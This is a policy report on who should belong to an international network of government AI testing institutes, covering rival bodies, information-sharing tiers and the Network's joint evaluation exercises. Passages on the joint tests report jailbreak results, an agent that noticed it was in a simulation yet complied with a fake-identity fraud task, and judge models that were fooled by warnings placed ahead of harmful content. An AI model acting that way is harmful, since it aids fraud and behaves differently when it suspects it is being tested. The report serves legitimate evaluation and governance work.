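# Membership of an international network for evaluating highly capable AI models: open to all governments or anchored in one bloc

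## What an AI evaluation network does and which bodies exist in 2026

An AI evaluation network is an arrangement among governments that test advanced AI models. The members compare methods, run some tests jointly and share some of what they learn. The main example in 2026 is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China.

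Governments disagree about who should belong to such a network. In an open network, any government may join on the same published terms. In a bloc-anchored network, one group of allied states supplies the founding members, sets the rules and decides who else may join. Founders can also reach agreement sooner by leaving open whether a rival state may join and deciding later, which is usually called strategic ambiguity. Judging between these designs requires some knowledge of what the members do together, because several other international bodies deal with AI and most do a different job.

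### Evaluations, and why governments run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help someone attack a hospital's computers. Its testers might build a mock hospital network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and a fixed budget, and count how often it gets in. The count depends partly on how realistic the mock network is and partly on elicitation, which means the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out the most a model can do. A team that prompts carelessly may call a model harmless when a more patient team would have found that it was dangerous. A successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence because the testers may have given up too early.

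Test items are the questions or tasks in an evaluation. They become less useful once developers can train models on them, because a high score may then reflect memorization. An evaluation becomes a validated test when several independent teams have run it and found that it measures what it is meant to measure, with known error. No single institute can do that, which is a good part of the reason for having a network.

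Governments mostly care about highly capable models, also called frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of ability. Many of them stay on the developer's own servers, so outsiders need the developer's consent to examine them before release. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and test it, including a government on bad terms with the country the model came from.

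The first AI safety institutes appeared in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to TIME, the British and American governments set them up to gain the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of cutting-edge models. Here, "AI safety institute" means any government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

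The underlying worry that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does persists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helped to convene in July 2026. Participants complained that outsiders can see little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally, beyond the safety frameworks and model cards (short documents describing a model) that the companies publish. One participant found this more alarming after OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Participants also generally wanted independent evaluation to extend beyond the government institutes.

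Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members take on only work that is urgent and important for AI safety, suited to the institutes' strengths, and better done together. Much of a testing office's work would fail the last condition. For example, an institute that wants to know whether one model can write malware may as well find out by itself.

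Some evaluation work does benefit from being done jointly. When two institutes run the same test on the same model and get different scores, they learn that the score depends on the tester as well as the model, which neither could have learned alone. A regulator in one country can use another country's result only if both measured in a comparable way. Small institutes can borrow methods they lack the resources to develop, and institutes that work in different languages can find failures that an English-only test would miss. Adan and colleagues include standards among their examples, and suggested that members seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Sharing test items also increases the risk of leaks, because each additional institute that holds them is another place from which they can leak.

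### Sharing tests is one job among four

International bodies concerned with AI do at least four jobs, and public debate tends to run them together.

One is assessing the science, which means that experts read the available research and report what is known, what is disputed and what is missing. They can do this without testing any models. Sharing tests means that governments exchange evaluation methods, software, results and sometimes test items. Setting standards means agreeing on a written norm that others can follow, such as the European standards that Tanner and colleagues mention as support for the EU's AI Act. Verifying compliance means checking whether a state or a company has kept a commitment, which requires an agreed commitment and a right of access. None of the international bodies described below has the job of verifying compliance today.

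The membership question in this report's title is about sharing tests, where wide membership has both benefits and risks. Wide membership has few drawbacks for assessing science, since most of the material is public anyway. A standard becomes more useful with each country that adopts it, and verification between rivals has little point unless the rival takes part. Sharing tests with more members brings more independent runs and more languages, but a test for a dangerous capability carries information about that capability, and a government that receives the test may use it for purposes the others dislike.

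In practice these jobs overlap. The Network's best-practice document, for example, looks much like an early draft of a standard. Anyone assessing a proposal for "international cooperation on AI safety" should therefore ask which job it covers, because a country may be a sensible partner for one and a poor partner for another.

### The Network, from Seoul to Seoul

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where a group of governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were potential members at the launch. In September, Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would instead be the final member at that stage. Signing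 the statement therefore did not guarantee membership. China was not on the list of members either, although it had attended the Bletchley summit, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the members' first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Four members came from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia), three from Europe (Britain, France and the European Union), two from North America (the United States and Canada) and one from Africa (Kenya). ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) names the United States as the first chair and lists three areas of work: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound), the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems.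 The Commerce Department announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, a joint statement on risk assessment and the findings of a first joint test.

The members also adopted a mission statement, in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes them as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation" and as "technical organisations". By this description, each seat is held by an office with a government mandate and some competence in testing. A state with no such office would presumably have to create one before it could join. The wording includes nothing about alliances, trade relationships or forms of government, so on these words alone a Chinese testing office could qualify as well as a Kenyan one. The Italian and German cases suggest that governments decided which members were actually selected.

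The next large change came in early December 2025, when the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. They adopted the present name, which replaces "safety" with measurement and evaluation, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sharper focus on long-term priorities. In the same press release, AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, argued that because companies develop and deploy advanced AI around the world, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". The network had the same ten members as a year before, which is somewhat at odds with that argument.

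In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul again, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and companies and civil society organisations attended. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the meeting took place as the Network completed its first best-practice document, and that members will turn next to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It again lists the ten founders, so the membership did not change in the two years after the list was settled, although the Network changed its name, its leadership and, to some extent, its subject.

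#### How active the American institute is

Much of the value of a seat depends on the United States, since most of the leading developers are American. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the US institute, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. The United States has also influenced the Network's technical work. AISI acknowledges that the best-practice document builds on a NIST publication.

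CAISI's standing inside its own government is less certain. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gave NIST only a consultative role. The order does not directly mention testing. In August, Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this new access would feed CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified, so if American testing moves towards the security agencies, CAISI may be free to share less with its partners abroad. For now the United States remains a working member of the Network, though it has given up the chair.

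### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025 the UN set up two bodies on AI, one for evidence and one for discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its first report, in July 2026, covered seven domains, from the trajectory of the science to child safety. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel argued that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that if they wait for conclusive evidence they may miss the chance to use it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise the panel's work. All of this work is assessment of the science, as defined above.

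The report also gives figures that help explain why two countries dominate the membership debate. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have about 10%.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's forum for governments, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 UN members. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Six months of consultation beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. This matters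 for any plan to attach a testing programme to a universal forum, because most of the governments attending would have a different priority.

The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because the General Assembly has so far given it no mandate beyond its second session, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate.

### WAICO

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with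 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and says the organisation is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

More states followed quickly. On 31 July, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed in the presence of a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August the total was 38, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still gave the number of founding members as 38, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua. Guo said China welcomed more countries and hoped they would join.

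WAICO has little institutional structure so far. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, finds only two organs in the agreement: a Council, which takes decisions and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", and a Secretariat. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo described China as the first country to do so. Guo also spoke of moving the organisation towards operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for Global South countries.

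Nothing in that programme amounts to testing models. The RCC, a regional organisation of communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI, which are mostly standard-setting work. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw no Western signatories and few African ones, and thought the launch was more about optics than clear commitments. They were speaking in July, before Togo and Sudan signed, and WAICO has had little time to make commitments because its founding states are still ratifying its treaty. On admission, however, WAICO is closer than the Network to the open model in whom it invites to join, though not yet in practice.

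### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The State Department coordinates it. It started in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration and, according to The Next Web, seven founders: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after that summit, and The Next Web counted 25 in August.

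The same summit produced a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which commits the United States and 34 other signatory countries to a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has drafted a letter discouraging the other signatories from joining rival initiatives, but had not sent it by August.

Neither arrangement tests models. Pax Silica's first concrete project is a digital platform to speed shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs offices. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. Several participants in the July discussion doubted that the group had much to offer without a public roadmap. They also thought many signatories had joined for reassurance about access to American frontier models, at a time when the US government was holding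 up the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5.

Pax Silica matters to an evaluation network because the Network's membership already overlaps heavily with this bloc, although the Network does not mention blocs when it describes its members. Six of Pax Silica's seven founders also belong to the Network, and with the EU's accession, at least seven of the Network's ten members have signed the Pax Silica declaration. The camps are not fully separate, however, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

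### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to use the G20, a forum of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to reach an agreement on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out the idea in September 2026 and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reporting from Politico. Three weeks earlier, a White House official had already said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami this December, and Britain then takes over the presidency.

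On 30 November Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" and gave some details. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Fourth, AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. Burnham promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

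On 4 December the compact was still a British proposal. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of further reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, friction inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. According to this summary, Britain's first task is to win consensus on technical standards for advanced AI. Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the summit that would adopt a compact takes place in Manchester in November 2027, but thinks Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically.

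The plan is mainly about principles and standards. Its third guardrail points towards experts verifying companies, but does not cover states checking one another. The plan is indirectly relevant to test-sharing because the government that coordinates the Network will also chair a forum in which China has a seat, and has just offered its testers' help beyond the Network's members. Burnham has not said whether China could take up that offer.

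### The bodies compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, or at the latest available count.

| Body | Members | Who may join | United States | China | Tests models | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Government testing offices; governments chose the original ten and nobody has joined since | Yes | No | Yes, through its members and in joint tests | Joint tests; first best-practice document |
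| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Individuals from all UN regions; states hold no seats | No state seat | No state seat | No | First report, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | All UN members already take part | Yes, at working level | Yes | No | One session; another in May 2027 |
| WAICO | 38 founding members (November 2026) | China invites all countries | No | Yes, as initiator and host | Not among its listed functions | Founding agreement, which China has ratified |
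| Pax Silica | 25 signatories (August 2026) | States that sign the US-led declaration | Yes, as leader | No | No | Nonbinding declaration; supply-chain pilot in preparation |
| AI Opportunity statement | 35 states | Signatories at the June 2026 summit | Yes | No | No | One joint statement |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | None yet | Britain is seeking agreement in the G20 | In the G20, with reservations | In the G20 | No; AISI offers its expertise | Four proposed guardrails |

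No body in the table both tests models and includes the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The Network tests models without China, while the Global Dialogue includes both countries but does no testing. The same would be true of the G20 if Britain got its compact. Anyone designing a network with both American and Chinese testers therefore has no example to copy in 2026. Either a testing body would have to admit China, or a forum that already includes China would have to start testing, which governments have shown little sign of wanting the UN to do.

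Interest in pooling evaluations extends beyond the Network's members. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to combine their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks. So far it is a call for partners. If enough partners join, states outside the Network will have a second place to take their tests.

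## Deciding what members share and how a test is validated across countries

Whether a government can safely join an evaluation network depends on what it would receive. A blank report template is harmless, but a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could do real damage. The Network's members committed in 2024 to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", as Thurnherr notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). They had still not agreed on what evaluators should share and what they should keep back, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. Founders who pick members before deciding what to share are guessing at the risk, and may exclude a state from receiving things they would happily publish.

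### From report templates to unreleased models

Testing offices can pass one another eight kinds of thing, which run roughly from harmless to very sensitive.

Reporting formats are the least sensitive thing members could share. They prompt evaluators to state the model version, the settings, the uncertainty and any ties to the developer. If a rival adopted one, others could read its reports, which would benefit everyone. Developers might learn to fill in the form without being candid. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), that rigid rules may encourage gaming. That risk is a reason to make the templates flexible, and flexible templates can still be shared with anyone.

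General methods, such as how to choose a benchmark or check an automated grader, are nearly as safe to share. A rival could use them to test its own models better, which other governments would probably welcome. Developers can tune their models to a method they know, so a published method becomes less useful over time. But secrecy would stop outsiders from finding mistakes in the methods, and on balance they can be public as long as they leave out dangerous detail.

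Sharing software carries a little more risk. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which put test questions to a model and record its answers, are already open to everyone. A rival or a developer could use them in research on making models more capable, though there are plenty of alternatives. The greater worry is that a hostile partner could hide a backdoor in jointly written code. A network can review every contribution and still let anyone use its software.

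Aggregate results are scores without the underlying questions and answers. If a rival's researchers learn that some model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, they know that the ability is within reach. Thurnherr thinks leaked results could steer competitors towards research they would otherwise have ignored. A competing developer also learns from the scores where a product is weak. Once a model is released, most scores could go to all members, and often to the public, because many outsiders can measure the same thing. Until then, they should stay with the developer, the institute that ran the test and any partner the developer accepts.

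Even an honest recipient of test items can cause harm by being careless. A developer that obtains the items can train a model on them, perhaps without noticing that they were in its data. Items about weapons or cyberattacks may also be useful in themselves to a rival, because some of these datasets contain detailed questions and answers on how to make the weapons or carry out the attacks. The Canadian institute would give such items only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the makers built and checked the dataset, possibly with invented examples.

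Elicitation techniques are sensitive because they improve the model under test. A rival can apply the same prompt or tuning method to its own system, and a developer can build it into a product. Well-known techniques are safe to share with anyone, but those that draw out a dangerous ability should stay among institutes that already trust each other on that subject.

Details of a model's weaknesses include working jailbreaks, inputs that bypass its safeguards. The model's developer needs them first because it can fix the fault, but a hostile state or a criminal could use them immediately. The Canadian institute would also send them securely to trustworthy government bodies, and it gives the Network's members as an example. Under that approach, admitting a state to the Network would also mean clearing it to receive jailbreaks, unless the rules said otherwise.

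Access to unreleased models is the most sensitive thing members could share. A rival government or competing developer could use it to find out what the next model can do, collect outputs to train its own model, or look for ways to steal the model. Few besides institutes that have an agreement with the developer can safely receive such access. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites a pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 that the American and British institutes ran together without the rest of the Network.

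This order is only approximate, because the subject of a test matters too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two states can compare how often models produce false or biased content without revealing anything sensitive, but that this is much harder with cyberattacks. A complete set of test items on bias is probably safer to share than a short summary of how a model helped design a pathogen.

### A three-tier proposal, and what happens if a rival joins

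Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, worked out how the British and American institutes might sort information before passing it to the Network. These two institutes risk more than most by sharing, since leading developers are based in their countries and often cooperate with them voluntarily.

The procedure starts with information that would build trust between members, add to their capacity or help them agree about risks. The institute then asks whether the information contains anything sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capability research or harm national security. If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer" and the institute shares it by default. If either answer is clearly yes, the information is "High Trust" and the institute keeps it from the Network for now, perhaps sharing it with one close ally. If the answers are unclear, the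 information is in a "Gray Area" and the institute decides case by case.

Thurnherr's "No Brainers" category covers lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, evaluation software, and definitions of an AI incident. The "Gray Area" covers detailed evaluation methods, unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities, and test results from after a model's release. "High Trust" information includes test results from before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and company secrets such as model weights.

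Both of the proposal's questions concern harm from what a recipient learns, so it does not cover harm to the test itself. A set of school mathematics problems contains no company secrets and threatens nobody's security, so the institutes would share it freely under these rules. If developers then trained on it, the members would lose a working test. The Canadian institute's later advice addresses this by treating contamination as a separate reason to withhold. Thurnherr's procedure could do the same by adding a third question, whether the information would still be useful for testing if a developer had it.

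The categories are also broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. "Detailed evaluation methods" covers both the tasks and the techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities, although it might be reasonable to share one with a state but not the other.

Thurnherr took the Network's membership as given, but the tiers also show what would change if a Chinese testing office joined. The No Brainers would be unaffected, since members could publish nearly all of them and have already published several. High Trust information would be largely unaffected too, because the two institutes would already be withholding it from their allies in the Network. The dispute over membership is therefore mostly about the middle tier, the Gray Area, where Britain or the United States might share a detailed method with Japan but refuse it to China.

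### Which work is safe to do with a rival

Members work with one another as well as exchange documents. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might push forward the most advanced capabilities everywhere, or it might help the rival catch up. It might also expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm directly, for example by tampering with a shared system.

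The paper then assesses four areas of work against these risks. It finds that research on verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) and writing shared protocols are easier areas than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not advise against the harder two. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what every party already knows. They are politically vulnerable, however, because states and companies have used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

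The verdict places an open evaluation network's main work in a harder area, but the reasons behind it are more encouraging. Evaluations measure a model without improving it, so Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on them is unlikely to advance the frontier directly. Most of the danger comes from a few components. One is elicitation. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompt that raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their systems. Another is a good numerical measure of a dangerous ability, because a state trying to build that ability could use it to track its progress. Joint testing may also require giving partners privileged access to models and test systems, which they could then compromise.

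Other parts of evaluation work look much safer. Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing general evaluation software or in studying why scores are unreliable. They also think global cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages. Early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a secure environment that keeps the test data private. If that becomes routine, a network could let a distrusted member benefit from a test without giving that member the test items.

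These are reasoned judgements without probabilities attached, and the benefits of each area were deliberately left for others to study. They broadly agree with Thurnherr, but that is not independent support because Thurnherr is a co-author. The most important judgement for membership is probably how much a rival would learn. Sharing a technique gives away little if it is already public or if the rival's own laboratories are close to the frontier.

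### How several countries validate a test

Validation has five steps and resembles the comparisons that national measurement institutes make before they accept one another's certificates. The teams first write a common protocol, which fixes the questions, the model version, the prompts, the limits on output and the scoring rule. Each team then runs the test separately, and the teams compare their scores, with margins of error. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the teams exchange code and records to look for the cause. Finally, they revise the test and run it again.

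The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's pilot in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. The members knew that the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to learn how to test together and cared little about the score.

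The GSM8K benchmark consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and asked it to write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, yet Singapore got 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they allowed the model to write. A model that reaches the length limit before stating its answer scores zero on that problem, even if its reasoning is good. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction.

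A smaller disagreement remained between the British and American scores, which differed by more than their margins of error (0.6 and 0.5 points) combined. This hardly matters for school mathematics, but it would matter for a dangerous capability if a regulator had set a threshold between the two scores.

The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests whether a model invents answers to questions when the answer is not in the text provided. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time on detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and scored 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. Britain and Singapore used basic instructions and scored 73.3 and 77.5. The gap came from how much effort each team put into getting a good performance, so debugging would not remove it. Institutes that want comparable scores have to agree beforehand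 on how much effort to spend, or report the whole range of scores.

The American institute alone ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave all the worked examples in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap.

Three teams using the same faulty question would all get the same wrong result, so even perfect agreement doesn't show that a test is valid. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which members share so much that nobody checks the work from a fresh starting point. Validation therefore requires someone to examine the questions as well as reproduce the scores.

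### The later joint exercises

The members have published results from two larger exercises since the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers safeguards in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of private information and another on cybersecurity. The Network first released the agent results at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

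| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Languages | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | English, and 14 languages in one benchmark | Three public benchmarks |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm |
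| Agents: fraud and leaks, 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | 156 tasks in each language |
| Agents: cybersecurity, 2025 | Britain, the EU's AI Office, Australia | Two openly released models, both unnamed | Not compared | 119 hacking tasks from two public benchmarks |

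The United States is not listed as a participant in either later exercise, although the cybersecurity testers used software from CAISI, the American institute. The other nine members all took part and mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. Singapore ran most of the language tests, and the others translated prompts and judged the answers. These exercises therefore drew on more expertise than the pilot but did less to check one institute's results against another's.

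#### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers sent requests involving privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third model, the judge, graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people then graded the answers again.

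Human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Vij and colleagues name both models but don't disclose which got which score, even though anyone can download and test either one. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model's rate of acceptable answers fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

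The judge was the least dependable part of the test. Its verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. A government without speakers of those languages would not have noticed these errors.

Translation caused a less obvious problem. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that refused would have earned credit for rejecting a legal request. The same test item can be valid in one member country and invalid in another, and a network with more legal systems would have this problem more often.

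#### Agents that handle private data or commit fraud

In the first agent strand, the testers gave each model simulated tools, such as email and file access, and observed how it handled harmful or risky tasks. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Grades from two judge models differed from human grades even more often than in the multilingual exercise, on 15% to 36% of tasks for the better judge and 23% to 41% for the other.

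It is unclear what these pass rates measure. The smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. The Canadian team that studied the transcripts suspected the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected its safety to fall as its Farsi improved. In harmless tasks, a model that failed for technical reasons could be marked as unsafe. The French institute recommended separate scores for malicious requests, hidden instructions and innocent tasks, because a single pass rate mixes all three.

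Unrealistic tools were another weakness. A simulated search of GitHub, a code-sharing site, rejected a command that works on the real site. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, at least twice for the larger model and five times for the smaller one in English. One of these agents was asked to create a fake identity and use it to apply for an American Social Security number. It went along with the task and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

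#### Agents that attack computer systems

To learn which settings change a score, the cybersecurity testers gave each model ten attempts at every task, along with standard hacking tools. With the usual prompt, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 11% on the harder one, Cybench. The weaker model succeeded in 57% and 8%. Doubling the amount of text the models could produce or removing one tool made almost no difference.

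Results varied by chance on about half the Intercode tasks (39 of 79 for one model and 45 for the other), with the same model succeeding in some attempts and failing in others. Five attempts were enough to remove most of the avoidable uncertainty, yet the fraud strand and the multilingual exercise reported single runs. The multilingual team had found its repeat runs in English and Japanese consistent enough, so chance may affect tests of agents more.

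Faulty test environments also caused errors. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13% of the stronger model's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed only because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". In another, the agents could not reach an internet file that opened normally in a browser. Such failures make a model look safer than it is, and every institute that copies the task will reproduce them.

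The report also contradicts itself about the effect of temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is. In the main analysis, Seah and colleagues find that the stronger model's success fell as testers raised the temperature, but their list of key findings attributes this to the weaker model. The error remained even though nine institutes contributed to the report, so a joint exercise evidently needs an outsider to check the final text too.

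### What the members agree on

The UK AISI summary of the San Diego discussions lists eight points of consensus. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat them, and set up the model to suit the purpose. They should check their results even when money is short, report each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that policymakers can follow them. They should give uncertainty estimates, make the test conditions realistic, and consider different languages and cultures. The American government also endorsed these points in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, though it did not take part in the two later exercises.

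The members could not settle five other questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability would lead to harm, what to test first when resources are limited, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, and what to share. Three institutes, writing as individual members, later published answers to some of these questions, including the Canadian advice on disclosure.

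In July 2026 the members turned part of the consensus into detailed guidance in *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). Several of its rules address faults that the joint exercises exposed. Evaluators who compare models should always score them the same way, though they may vary the prompts to bring out each model's best performance. They should keep full logs, along with the exact version of the model and the code, and check automated judges against human graders.

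The guidance is most specific about tuning. An evaluator who adjusts prompts until the score rises, and then reports that score, has fitted the method to the questions. To prevent this, the guidance has evaluators split the test items into three separate groups. They explore with a handful, perhaps two to five, tune on 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen for the final result. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large test can use a smaller proportion for tuning.

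The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, attacking safeguards, testing agents, and measuring how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. These exclusions include most of the sensitive work in an AI safety institute. The members have also put the document online, so testers in China and Kenya can read the same text. So far, the Network's joint publications have mostly been safe to share with any government. Members may exchange more in private, and they plan to work next on agents, where sensitive questions will be harder to avoid.

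### How wide sharing spoils a test

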